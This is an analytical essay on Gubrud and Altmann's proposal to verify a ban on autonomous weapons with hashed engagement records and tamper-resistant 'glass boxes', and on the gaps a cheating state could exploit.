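# Gubrud and Altmann's proposal for verifying a ban on autonomous weapons

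## What the treaty would ban and why a ban is hard to check

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) is an eight-page working paper on how states could check a ban on autonomous weapons, which are, broadly, weapons that can pick out and attack targets without waiting for a human. Its principal authors are the physicists Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund, who has studied the technical side of disarmament since 1985. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and other scholars who want international limits on military robots. ICRAC released the paper on May 31, 2013, and Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, described its technical part as a first conceptual sketch. The convention in the title does not exist. Gubrud and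 Altmann imagined it to work out how anyone could gather and judge evidence of whether a state was complying, a process called verification.

The paper appeared six months after the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which sets American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, the abstract of a talk, Gubrud took the directive as a sign that the Pentagon meant to develop, acquire and use such weapons. Much of the paper's vocabulary also comes from the directive, including the term "semi-autonomous weapon", which means a weapon that may find and track targets by itself but attacks only those a human operator has selected.

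### The same drone in both roles

An ordinary armed drone sends video to a distant operator, who decides what to attack and gives the command. Nothing about the airframe, sensors or missiles requires a human to make that decision. If a semi-autonomous drone can already identify targets, rank them and steer the attack once a person gives the command, making it fully autonomous might take no more than a software switch, as Gubrud and Altmann put it. A simpler drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need a software update.

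To rule out that a weapon can act autonomously, an inspector would have to read its code. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks armed forces would find that far too intrusive. He adds that it would settle little even if they agreed, because the owner could load a modified version soon after the inspectors left. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann, concedes that even clear and well-documented software is hard to interpret, and a state with something to hide could obscure or encrypt it. The hardware is not much help either. Inspectors could reasonably infer that a vehicle acts alone if it has neither a cockpit nor a data link to an operator, but a vehicle with one of these might still be able to act alone.

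A wider ban would avoid the difficulty. If states gave up all armed vehicles without a crew, inspectors could check compliance largely by looking at the vehicles. Most have no room for people, and their capacity to carry weapons is visible from the outside, in bomb bays, machine guns or mounting points under the wings. Altmann cites precedents in European arms control, where states inspected one another's bases and observed one another's maneuvers. He considers this the best ban for both security and verification, but unachievable, because about 40 countries, by his count, own armed drones and will not give them up any time soon.

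Gubrud and Altmann saw one chance of catching a violation before an attack. A fully autonomous weapon of real military value would need long development and many trials in autonomous mode, and they thought a state would struggle to conceal work on that scale. That seems right, but only if the treaty comes before the trials, because a state that had already finished them would have none left to hide. In 2024 Altmann still believed the treaty could come first, since in his view weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes weapons that can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep in a semi-autonomous role. It also covers the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use since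 February 2025 that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the same summer, states that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, though the same passage calls the V2U fully autonomous.

Gubrud and Altmann wrote that it is "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon has no autonomous option, so they proposed that inspectors check whether a human ordered a particular attack. Inspectors would do this after the attack, using sealed records kept by the attacking state. The idea drew on ICRAC's Berlin Statement of 2010, which held that at least one person must be responsible and legally accountable for any decision to use force. By 2014 Gubrud could link it to "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats were increasingly using. It meant that a human must have enough information, time and power over the weapon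 to be answerable for the attack.

### What states would promise

A state that joined the convention would agree not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use weapon systems "capable of autonomous target selection and engagement" ("engagement" means attack in military usage). It would not let any machine under its jurisdiction select and attack targets autonomously. It would also ensure that an accountable human had selected the target and decided to attack each time a robotic weapon used force, whether or not the force was lethal and whatever the target.

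Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Gubrud and Altmann say no inspector can establish what a machine could do, so their technical scheme does little to verify the ban on capable weapons. It does support the duty to have a human decide, because that duty concerns events, which leave traces. For the ban, they rely on older tools. States would declare the weapons they were scrapping and the programs they were ending. National laws would punish violations and require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part and to report what they knew. An international treaty implementing organization would run inspections and inquiries, and an independent watchdog would cover what these measures missed, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for the treaties on those weapons.

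A ban that nobody can fully verify can still be worth keeping, partly because states do honor some bans that have no compliance measures. The paper's examples are the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. Gubrud and Altmann don't rely on this comparison, because autonomous weapons may bring a serious military advantage and the line between allowed and banned weapons is easy to cross, so they wanted strong compliance measures. They also thought a declared ban would give more time, since states could renounce fully autonomous weapons first and work out more detailed limits as they came to understand the technology. The legal terms rest on a moral claim that people have a human right not to suffer violence on the decision of a machine.

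### Autonomous and automatic

Gubrud and Altmann define "autonomous" as functioning independently of human action, even if a human is watching and could step in. A mousetrap would fit that definition, so they distinguish "autonomous" from "automatic". An autonomous system takes in and processes more complex information, and it turns that information into behavior in a more complex way. They believe a numerical threshold on some measure of complexity could separate the two, but they propose no such measure and offer a simpler definition instead.

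The simpler definition lists the steps in an attack: acquiring a target, tracking it, identifying it, grouping it with others, selecting it, prioritizing it and engaging it. A weapon that performs any of these steps independently of human action counts as an autonomous weapon, and one that performs all of them counts as fully autonomous.

Gubrud and Altmann take the phrase "engagement-related functions" and much of their list from the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which allows a machine to perform these functions on its own while a human still selects the targets. Under their definition, however, one such function is enough to make a weapon autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon that tracks its own targets would therefore count as autonomous, yet they plan safeguards on the assumption that the convention will permit semi-autonomous weapons.

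The treaty's obligations prohibit autonomous selection and engagement, without using the label "autonomous weapon." That label may therefore mean the larger class of weapons that needs rules, and "fully autonomous weapon" the smaller class that states must give up. This reading only partly works, because the smaller class leaves out some weapons the treaty is plainly meant to stop. If an operator groups the targets on a screen and the drone does everything else, including choosing which to attack, the drone is not fully autonomous because it does not perform every function. The obligations would still prohibit it, because no human selected the target. The dividing line is therefore human selection. The Pentagon draws the same line, and Gubrud and Altmann's main complaint about it is that nobody can tell what "selection" means.

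So broad a definition also takes in a good many old and simple devices. The treaty would exclude these as merely automatic, and the paper names three: proximity fuses, which set off a warhead when it comes near something, mines, and heat-seeking missiles. The drafters could make the list exhaustive or treat it as a set of typical examples, with general criteria such as the type and complexity of the weapon. It is a practical solution and not a very principled one. A mine attacks whoever steps on it, with no human choosing the victim, and it escapes only because its mechanism is crude. (Mines also fall outside the US directive, and anti-personnel mines have a treaty of their own.)

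The treaty would also permit a few weapons that are clearly fully autonomous, namely defenses against incoming projectiles, such as missiles and artillery shells, that arrive too fast for a human to respond. To keep the exception narrow, Gubrud and Altmann would require the weapon to protect a place or vehicle with people in it. An accountable human would have to supervise it, with as much time and information as possible to call off a mistaken attack. The weapon must never attack people, and if a human could still react, it should wait until safety requires an automatic response.

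### What counts as a human decision

The ban now depends mostly on the human, so the paper sets a standard for what that human must know and do. It divides these duties between an accountable commander, under whose authority the attack takes place, and an accountable operator, who controls the weapon. One person may fill both roles.

The commander must know enough to tell combatants from noncombatants, to judge that the military aim outweighs the risk to civilians, and to follow the other rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The standard is severe because the commander must be able to do all this "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". If the information falls short, the commander must hold fire. The operator needs enough control to make an unintended attack nearly impossible, and must refuse to use a system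 that does not provide it. Neither may use the limits of the equipment as an excuse.

Read literally, the condition on preprocessing would rule out nearly every sensor display. A camera processes its signal before a picture reaches the screen, and a radar display shows only processed data. Gubrud and Altmann presumably meant processing that replaces part of the operator's judgment, such as a colored box that labels a shape as a tank, but a treaty would have to define where such processing begins.

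Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring deliberate physical acts at the console. When the system indicates several possible targets, the operator would have to take an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to select one, and then another to start the attack. The console might ask for confirmation. The treaty might also forbid control through a brain-computer interface, where a mere thought could count as an order. It would still be hard to tell from a record of these acts whether the operator really exercised judgment.

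The physicists' requirements grew out of a complaint about the US directive, which separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a human operator has selected the target. The distinction therefore depends on what "selected" means. In 2012 the Department of Defense defined target selection as "the determination that" a target or specific group of targets "is to be engaged". Gubrud and Altmann asked whether, in practice, the operator must move a cursor onto the target, and whether saying "Go" is enough if the screen shows only one group of targets.

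The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued on January 25, 2023, now defines target selection as "the identification of" a target or specific group "for engagement". The change does not answer the complaint and may make the problem slightly worse. The earlier wording, a determination that something is to be attacked, at least sounded like a decision. The same glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to handle "identifying potential targets" by itself, so only the words "for engagement" now distinguish that task from the target selection reserved for the operator.

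In other respects the newer text is clearer. The interface must show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. But the revision kept the definition of an autonomous weapon system, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted, and the official in charge told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. That is looser than requiring a human decision for each attack, though a defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026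 maintained that under the directive a human has always been "in the loop".

According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the 2023 version was still the governing policy that June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. In July, CSIS still considered the update pending.

### Four weapons under the definitions

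Many warships carry a fast-firing gun, such as the American Phalanx, as a last defense against missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots targets with no further command, which makes it a fully autonomous weapon. The treaty would allow it under the defensive exception if the ship has people aboard, an accountable human supervises, and the gun waits for a human decision whenever there is time for one. The exception would no longer apply if the crew left the gun in automatic mode against a manned speedboat. The 2012 American directive similarly exempted supervised weapons of this kind from senior review when they defended crewed bases and vehicles. In 2023, the Department of Defense extended that exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A gun that protects an uncrewed ship could therefore be exempt from senior review under American policy, but the treaty's exception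 would not cover it because no human life is at stake.

A heat-seeking missile follows a hot engine after the pilot fires it. Because it tracks the target by itself, it meets the "any function" test and would be banned if it were not on the list of exclusions. The Pentagon reaches a similar result by counting fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets an operator chose. The Pentagon seems to have the better test here, judging by Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Homing on a radio signal is not obviously more complex than homing on heat, so a treaty that excluded weapons for being simple might exempt the Harpy as well as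 the missile, even though a pilot chose the missile's target and nobody chose the Harpy's.

Drones that propose targets for approval are the most important case for the treaty to get right, because they are now common. Altius drones, from the American company Anduril, can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. American policy classifies this as semi-autonomous use, but the drone is an autonomous weapon under the paper's definition. Its use would be lawful only if the commander could judge the target without relying on the drone's suggestion. For example, an operator could lawfully approve an attack after seeing a clear picture of a gun crew, but not after seeing only a blurred shape and a label.

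The Altius also exposes a gap in the treaty's obligations. Just Security reports that it can carry out the whole mission by itself, so the treaty would prohibit it as "capable of" autonomous selection and engagement, however its owner used it. But the paper does not define "capable." If the word covers whatever a drone could do after a software change, the ban would include a large share of the remotely operated weapons that the treaty is supposed to permit. If it covers only what the drone can do with its current software, checking the ban would require inspecting that software, which Gubrud and Altmann have ruled out.

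The last case is a drone that loses its link after a human has chosen the target. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself in the attack, could keep pursuing a selected target without a connection. This seems to satisfy the treaty's central duty, because a human selected the target and decided to attack, but the operator can no longer call the attack off. The Department of Defense addressed this situation in 2012. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it was not to select and attack anything an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text drops that clause, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit.

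Judging whether an attack would be banned gets harder when the human has chosen a group of targets. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritize targets within them and fly on after losing the signal. A harder example comes from Just Security. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and neither does the paper. The paper requires a human to select the target of each attack but allows for selection among "target groups", and it sets no limit on how large a group may be or how long ago the operator chose it.

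## How sealed records would show that a human ordered an attack

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme depends on recordings that the attacking state makes and keeps. A state that broke the treaty would want to edit a recording before inspectors saw it, and even a compliant state would not want to hand over footage of its operations during a war. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that the state keep the recording but hand over a short code, called a hash, that would expose any later change.

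### What a hash does

A hash function is a published procedure that turns a file of almost any length into a code of fixed length. It needs no secret key, so anyone who has the file can compute the same code. Gubrud and Altmann do not choose a particular function, but a common one is SHA-256, which appears in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). SHA-256 accepts files of up to 2^64 bits, about two million terabytes, and always produces a code of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

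The standard calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two different files that produce the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are far more possible files than 256-bit codes, but a brute-force search for one would take roughly 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits. Changing even one bit of a file will almost certainly change its hash.

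If inspectors could work back from a hash to a file, they could reconstruct video that the state wanted to keep secret. A state that could find two files with the same hash could prepare a truthful record and a flattering one, and later produce whichever suited it.

A hash can still reveal the contents of a file that is short or predictable. If a record contained only "yes" or "no", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched. Camera footage contains enough random noise to make guessing impractical, but a brief log from a weapon might not. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

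Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes hashing a weapon's software so that inspectors can tell whether a state has changed it since they examined it. Gubrud and Altmann propose hashing the record of an attack instead, which doesn't require anyone to examine the software.

### One attack, from the console to the weapon

Suppose an operator at a ground station is controlling an armed drone. At 14:03:07 she orders it to fire at a vehicle, and at 14:03:09 it fires.

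The console continuously records the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands it receives, and a separate camera view of the console that includes the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores codes that identify the accountable operator and the accountable commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest encrypting these codes and keeping them in physical keys that both people must guard at all times and without which the weapon will not operate. They concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, but the keys and the camera are meant to make a false account hard to construct.

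The engagement record is the part of this recording from just before the operator selects the target through her command to fire. The system computes the record's hash, H1. A glass box at the console stores H1 and the time of the command, 14:03:07, which together form the use of force identifier. The state keeps the full record in its own archive.

The box is called "glass" because its hardware and software are public, so inspectors can check that it records accurately and the host state can check that it collects nothing else. The paper leaves open whether the glass box computes the hash or receives it from the console. Computing the hash in the box would be safer, because the console belongs to the state and could supply the hash of something other than the live recording.

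The drone carries another glass box, which detects the shot itself, receives a signal from the weapon, or does both. It stores the time, 14:03:09, and a hash of the data the drone generated. The drone keeps the data until the state downloads them. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the normal control link, and the drone's glass box stores a copy. This happens after the shot, so it does not slow the attack.

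| Holder | Contents after the invented attack |
|---|---|
| The state's archive | The full engagement record and, after download, the drone's data |
| Glass box at the console | H1 and the command time, 14:03:07 |
| Glass box on the drone | The time of the shot, 14:03:09; a hash of the drone's data; a copy of H1 and 14:03:07 |
| Treaty implementing organization | Nothing until it collects the contents of both glass boxes |

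Inspectors can compare the times in the two boxes before they see any video. The command came two seconds before the shot, so it could have caused the shot. If the drone had fired at 14:03:05, it could not have been obeying this command. The comparison works only if the two clocks differ by less than the time between command and shot. The paper does not explain how to keep the clocks synchronized.

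The copy of H1 on the drone is evidence that this drone and this console were in contact. Nobody could have loaded it before the attack, because H1 depends on a recording that did not yet exist, but someone might load it afterwards, on the ground. To rule that out, the drone's box would also have to record when H1 arrived, which the paper does not mention.

### From the download to the inquiry

Some weeks later, inspectors from the treaty implementing organization check that the glass boxes work and that the state has installed them properly, then copy the contents into the organization's repository. Until then, the state holds every copy of H1, and only the boxes' resistance to tampering keeps it from substituting another hash. Once the organization has its own copy, editing the record no longer helps the state.

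Suppose the inspectors come 20 days after the attack. A month after the attack, an officer cuts three seconds from the archived video because they show the operator looking away from the screen. When the organization asks for the record half a year later, it runs the hash function over the file it receives and gets H2. The unaltered file would have produced H1, so the organization knows that this is not the file the console sealed.

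The mismatch does not show what the officer removed or that the drone acted alone. An archivist who innocently converted the video to a newer format would cause the same mismatch, so the state would have to preserve every file bit for bit. If the hashes match, the investigators can check what was on the screen, whether the operator's hands moved and whose keys were in use, and then judge whether the commander knew enough to approve the attack.

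Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details to an inquiry, and perhaps hand over the record in encrypted form. But a single hash covers the whole file, so if the state blurred one corner of the video to hide a sensor reading, the hash would no longer match. One solution would be to divide the record into parts and hash each separately.

*Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report by Patton and Podvig for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed a similar method for nuclear missiles. A state would publish a separate hash for each of 200 empty missile silos, reveal two entries chosen at random, and open one of those silos to view. Satellites could then confirm that the silo was empty, but outsiders have no such direct way to check the record of an attack.

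The organization would store very little data. A 32-byte hash and an 8-byte time stamp take up 40 bytes per attack, or 40 megabytes for a million attacks, about as much as one minute of video at five megabits per second. Storing the drone's own hash and time as well, plus its copy of the identifier, would bring the total to 120 megabytes.

Anyone who broke into this database could read the time stamps. Gubrud and Altmann say an intruder would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true just of the hashes. If the organization also recorded which console or weapon each entry came from, as it would need to do to find the right record later, an intruder could count a unit's attacks and see when they took place. The information would be weeks or months old if inspectors collected it in person, but an enemy might still find it useful.

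### Altmann's version of 2024

By 2024 Altmann had worked out more practical details. In his version, "black boxes" at the control station and on the weapon hold the full data, which stay under national control, while the glass boxes hold only hashes and times. Recording continues until shortly after the command to fire. Altmann also adds the weapon's hash and time to the use of force identifier, which in 2013 contained only the console's hash and time.

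Altmann rules out monitoring attacks as they happen because he thinks it would be too intrusive, could hamper military action and would give enemies ways to obtain useful information. The organization would instead request a record once it no longer mattered to the fighting, probably after some months but not much more than a year. That delay may be too short in a long war, in which a unit could still be using the same equipment and tactics a year later.

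The organization could get the hashes sooner if control stations copied the contents of their glass boxes to a national server, from which the organization could download them over a secure channel. This would shorten the period in which the state holds the only copies, but the time stamps would be more recent and therefore more sensitive.

The channel and any digital signatures used with the identity keys would need up-to-date cryptography. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) interprets a US warning from December 2026 as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used for secure connections and signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The warning does not list hash functions among the methods to replace, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its newer standards.

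The way attacks are chosen for examination has also changed. In the 2013 version, the organization could request a record only if it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. A year later Gubrud and Altmann raised the possibility of a quota of random inspections, and Altmann's 2024 version allows both random checks and challenges.

Random checks could be quite effective even if the organization examined only a small share of all attacks. If one recorded attack in a hundred were illegal, a random sample of 100 records would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one illegal attack (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). A sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance. But the sample could not include attacks missing from the database, and investigators would still have to recognize an illegal attack from its record.

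A challenge would start from evidence outside the database. Altmann's examples are a reaction that seems too fast for a human and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds the wreckage of downed drones and intercepted communications. The accused state could use the sealed record to answer, for instance by showing that an operator had ordered the attack well before the drone appeared to react.

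Drones that destroy themselves in the attack need a different procedure, because the glass box on board would be lost with them. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station store the data and compute both hashes. This preserves the drone's record but weakens the check, since both hashes come from the same place and inspectors cannot examine the drone for the console's identifier. Expendable drones are now so common that this procedure might have to cover a large share of attacks, and Altmann says the rules for it still need to be devised.

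Automatic defensive guns do not fit the procedure well either. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann call for proof that an accountable commander and operator were in charge of these weapons too, but in automatic mode there is no command time to compare with the time of firing. A record could perhaps show who switched on the automatic mode, who was supervising and whether that person had a chance to intervene. Altmann lists these guns among the matters that need further study.

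He expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and the software for hashing and secure downloads exists. The hashing would indeed cost almost nothing, but the cost of the glass boxes is harder to judge because they would have to resist tampering by a government and also fit on small, cheap drones.

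States could try the system without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests using it as a voluntary confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A government accused of letting a drone choose its own target could then release the recording, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had edited it since the attack. A government with something to hide could decline, so the voluntary version would mostly help states that had evidence in their favor.

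Neither form of the scheme is ready for use. Altmann proposes testing the glass boxes, hash functions and data transfers in simulations before states cooperate on hardware trials. He suggests modeling those trials on joint nuclear disarmament projects, such as the United Kingdom-Norway Initiative.

### Measures around the records

Sealed records cover only weapons that carry the necessary equipment, so Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty implementing organization, which would periodically inspect each weapon's glass box. Finding an unregistered weapon on a battlefield would be grounds for an inquiry, regardless of what its software could do.

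Altmann also proposes that states exchange descriptions of their uncrewed weapons. His models are the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, and the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures that was still valid when he wrote. Under these arrangements, states supply photographs of their equipment and, for tanks, the gun caliber and unladen weight. He would add the size of each uncrewed weapon. Such a registry seems practical for large drones that fly many missions, but it would be much more work for small expendable ones because, according to Kallenborn, Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones.

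In their 2014 post, Gubrud and Altmann proposed that inspectors, in addition to their work with the glass boxes, routinely visit the places where states develop, test, manufacture, store and deploy remotely operated or nearly autonomous weapons. Altmann later added inspections of bases and observation of maneuvers. He would prefer that the treaty's implementing organization carry out this work, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does for its treaty. States could also inspect one another, but he considers that less suitable for a worldwide agreement.

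The duty under national law to report violations could be important for exposing forged records, because operators, technicians and archivists would probably know about a forgery long before any inspector did. Altmann would add witness statements and searches of the internet, where footage of an attack might appear within hours.

The independent watchdog, run by non-governmental groups, could gather the same kinds of evidence. It is modeled on the landmine monitor, which became a respected means of verification without being an official inspectorate. The proposal does not give the watchdog a right to demand sealed records, but the watchdog could publish findings that might give the organization enough reason to request one.

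States would also keep using satellites and other intelligence to look for the large banned programs that Gubrud and Altmann thought would be hard to hide. A state with serious suspicions could raise them privately, ask for formal consultations or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could withdraw from the treaty, which the 2013 paper calls highly provocative and destabilizing.

Gubrud and Altmann consider these measures together sufficient to verify a ban on fully autonomous weapons designed to attack people and "nonstrategic military targets". They say that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger measures, which states could add to the treaty later. They also say that weapons for attacking major weapon systems, perhaps in swarms, could be among the most valuable militarily, and warn that states might secretly prepare such options. States could therefore be most tempted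 to cheat in the cases for which Gubrud and Altmann make the weakest claims about verification.

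## What the records can and cannot prove

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI policy, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It made this assessment in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report that also opposes a global ban. But the commission thought that binding limits would probably need verification, and it urged the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to find ways of showing other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details.

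Altmann quoted the verdict in 2024 and offered the sealed records as his answer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because he accepts that nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon has no autonomous mode. He claims only that investigators can check afterwards, "with an adequate degree of certainty", whether a human controlled an attack. For such checks to verify a treaty, five things have to be true:

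1. Every attack by a robotic weapon leaves a record.
2. The record was true when the system sealed it.
3. A recorded command shows that a human exercised judgment.
4. The risk of discovery months later deters cheating.
5. States will accept the recording and the inspections.

This list is a reconstruction, because Gubrud and Altmann never set out their case as premises. The objections are also inferences from their published design, except those attributed to a named critic.

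### Attacks without records

An undeclared weapon has no glass box, so the organization's database has no record of its attacks. Registration is supposed to prevent this, but small autonomous weapons are easy to make. Kallenborn notes that building a simple one takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. A state could build a few thousand unregistered drones without a distinctive factory that inspectors could find.

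Even if someone witnesses an undeclared attack, it may be hard to show that its record is missing. Suppose an army makes 2,000 drone attacks a day and a witness can time an explosion to within five minutes either way. On average, about 14 recorded attacks will fall within that ten-minute window. The state could hand over the record of a lawful attack from that window, and to detect the substitution, investigators would have to notice that the picture did not match the site. In 2014 Gubrud mentioned in passing that the records might also tie an attack to a place, and the scheme should probably require this.

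Some records will be lost without any cheating. If a drone fires a missile and then crashes, its glass box may be lost too, leaving a record of the command but not of the time of the shot. Jamming is a bigger problem, because the console sends its identifier to the drone after the shot, over the link the enemy is trying to block. Altmann's variant for drones that destroy themselves also needs a working link just before impact, when the drone may be close to the enemy's jammers.

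Suppose a state makes 100,000 lawful attacks in a year and loses the drone's data from a fifth of them. If it makes another 1,000 attacks autonomously and blames jamming for the missing data, the number of attacks without data rises from 20,000 to 21,000, which would hardly look suspicious. The organization could not treat every missing record as a violation without accusing honest states too. Sealing a record at launch as well, while the link still works, would be a partial remedy, since it would at least show who sent the drone and where.

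### False before sealing

A matching hash does not prove that the file was true to begin with. If a state seated an operator at the console, let the drone choose the target, and had the console log a command to fire at the right moment, the recording would still match its hash.

The glass boxes time the command and the shot separately, so the false command would have to come first. The drone would have to signal the console before firing and then wait, which would take time and require a working link. Altmann considers faster reaction the strongest military motive for autonomy, so the state would lose much of the advantage it sought by cheating. It could not log false commands all day in case the drone fired, because inspectors would find hundreds of commands without shots. Deception would be easier against a fixed target such as an airfield, where the state could choose the time of the attack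 in advance and feed prepared video to the console.

Nobody appears to have built or simulated the whole scheme, and in 2024 Altmann still listed a systematic study of cheating among the work to be done. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes the most similar device, a prototype for nuclear inspections that costs about $100. It reads a memory card, computes a hash of each file, sorts the hashes and hashes the sorted list to produce a single code, which both sides write down. If the host later withholds a secret file and supplies only its hash, the inspectors can still confirm that the other files are unaltered. In a demonstration, the method worked with one file missing and detected that a red circle had been added to a photograph.

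The same method would let a state withhold parts of an engagement record. But the Hash Box starts with data from devices both sides trust, whereas the recording in the autonomous weapons scheme comes from a console that belongs to the state under investigation.

The box itself is also hard to verify, because someone could reprogram it to display whatever code the inspectors expect when they check its software. Hughes and colleagues therefore planned to add 32 switches, so that an inspector could enter a number for the box to hash together with its own program. Storing the correct hash for every switch setting would take 2^32 × 32 bytes, or about 137 gigabytes, roughly a million times the chip's program memory. But the genuine program fills only a quarter of that memory, so an altered program could still keep a copy of it and hash that. The team considered filling the rest with pseudorandom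 numbers to leave no room for a copy.

They would also give the box to the other side after each use, to take apart if it wished. A glass box would instead stay on a weapon in the field for weeks or months, under the control of the government with the most reason to alter it.

Sealing data in flight seems feasible. The University of Southampton's *Student engineers achieve world-first in blockchain black box for drones* (2026) describes a live demonstration in which an autonomous drone wrote operational and sensor data to a shared digital ledger as it flew. Like a hash, the ledger protects data from later changes, but it would also preserve any false sensor readings.

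### Approval in two seconds

Suppose the software draws a box around a vehicle and labels it a target, and the operator approves the attack two seconds later, as she does with every suggestion. The record is complete and authentic. The attack would still break the treaty if the commander relied on the label, but no camera can record whether the commander did.

The records would show extreme cases. If an operator approves a target a fifth of a second after it appears, she did not have time to look at it. If the picture is a blur and the commander had no other information, the decision must have rested on the label. The identity codes could also show that one operator approved 40 attacks in a minute, an average of 1.5 seconds each.

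Ordinary cases are harder, partly because the system seals a record only when there is an attack. An operator who approved 50 of 500 suggestions would leave as many sealed records as one who approved 50 of 50, although the second looks much more like a rubber stamp. The sealed portion also begins just before the operator selects the target, so it might not show whether she had been watching a building for an hour or had just sat down. Sealing the whole shift would fix both problems, but the state would have to preserve much more footage and might have to reveal more of it.

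Some of the judgment may happen before anything reaches the operator. Drone Wars' *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* describes Asgard, a prototype British Army network that uses AI to identify and prioritize targets and suggest weapons. The head of the army, Sir Roly Walker, said that the whole digital targeting process had once taken hours or even days and now took "seconds or minutes". That is not the time a person spends on the decision. An engagement record from such a network could show an operator carefully considering the one target on her screen, but omit how the software had picked it from hundreds.

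Gubrud and Altmann would require operators to take deliberate actions at the console, but these guard only against accidental approval. A treaty could add a minimum viewing time, which inspectors could easily check. But an operator can look at a screen for ten seconds without thinking about what it shows, so the records would prove that a human acted, and investigators would have to infer whether the operator had thought about the decision.

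### Discovery after the war

In 2014 Gubrud argued that being able to investigate suspected autonomous attacks should be "a sufficient deterrent". That is plausible for small or long wars, in which a government still cares about sanctions and its reputation when investigators open the records. The records could also settle disputes that now drag on. A sealed record might have resolved one about a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Kallenborn recalls a UN report from March 2021 alleging that the drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defense industries denied that anyone had used the drone that way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

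Even 10,000 authentic records of human commands in past attacks would not show whether the same drones could operate without them, so a state could still have an autonomous mode in reserve for a major war. In *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle* (2015), a German article on preventive arms control that cites the glass box, Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler concluded that classifying weapons by their technical features could not completely solve the verification problem, because autonomy depends on software.

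Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said verification should detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. If a war is over in weeks, records that investigators open months later fail this test. Mittelsteadt adds that weaker methods can still discourage cheating by leaving a state unsure whether it will be caught. That uncertainty would probably do little to deter a government that thought it was fighting for survival.

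Gubrud and Altmann reply that the necessary testing would be hard to hide, which is a good answer for swarms. An army that wants hundreds of drones to attack a fleet together will need to hold exercises with many drones, and other states may notice that there are too few operators to control them all.

The reply is much weaker for a single drone that picks its own target. A state could openly test the software for recognizing, tracking and ranking targets, because semi-autonomous weapons use it too. It could also run the autonomous mode in the background during lawful, remotely controlled attacks and compare the software's choices with the operator's. Satellite images would show nothing unusual about these tests.

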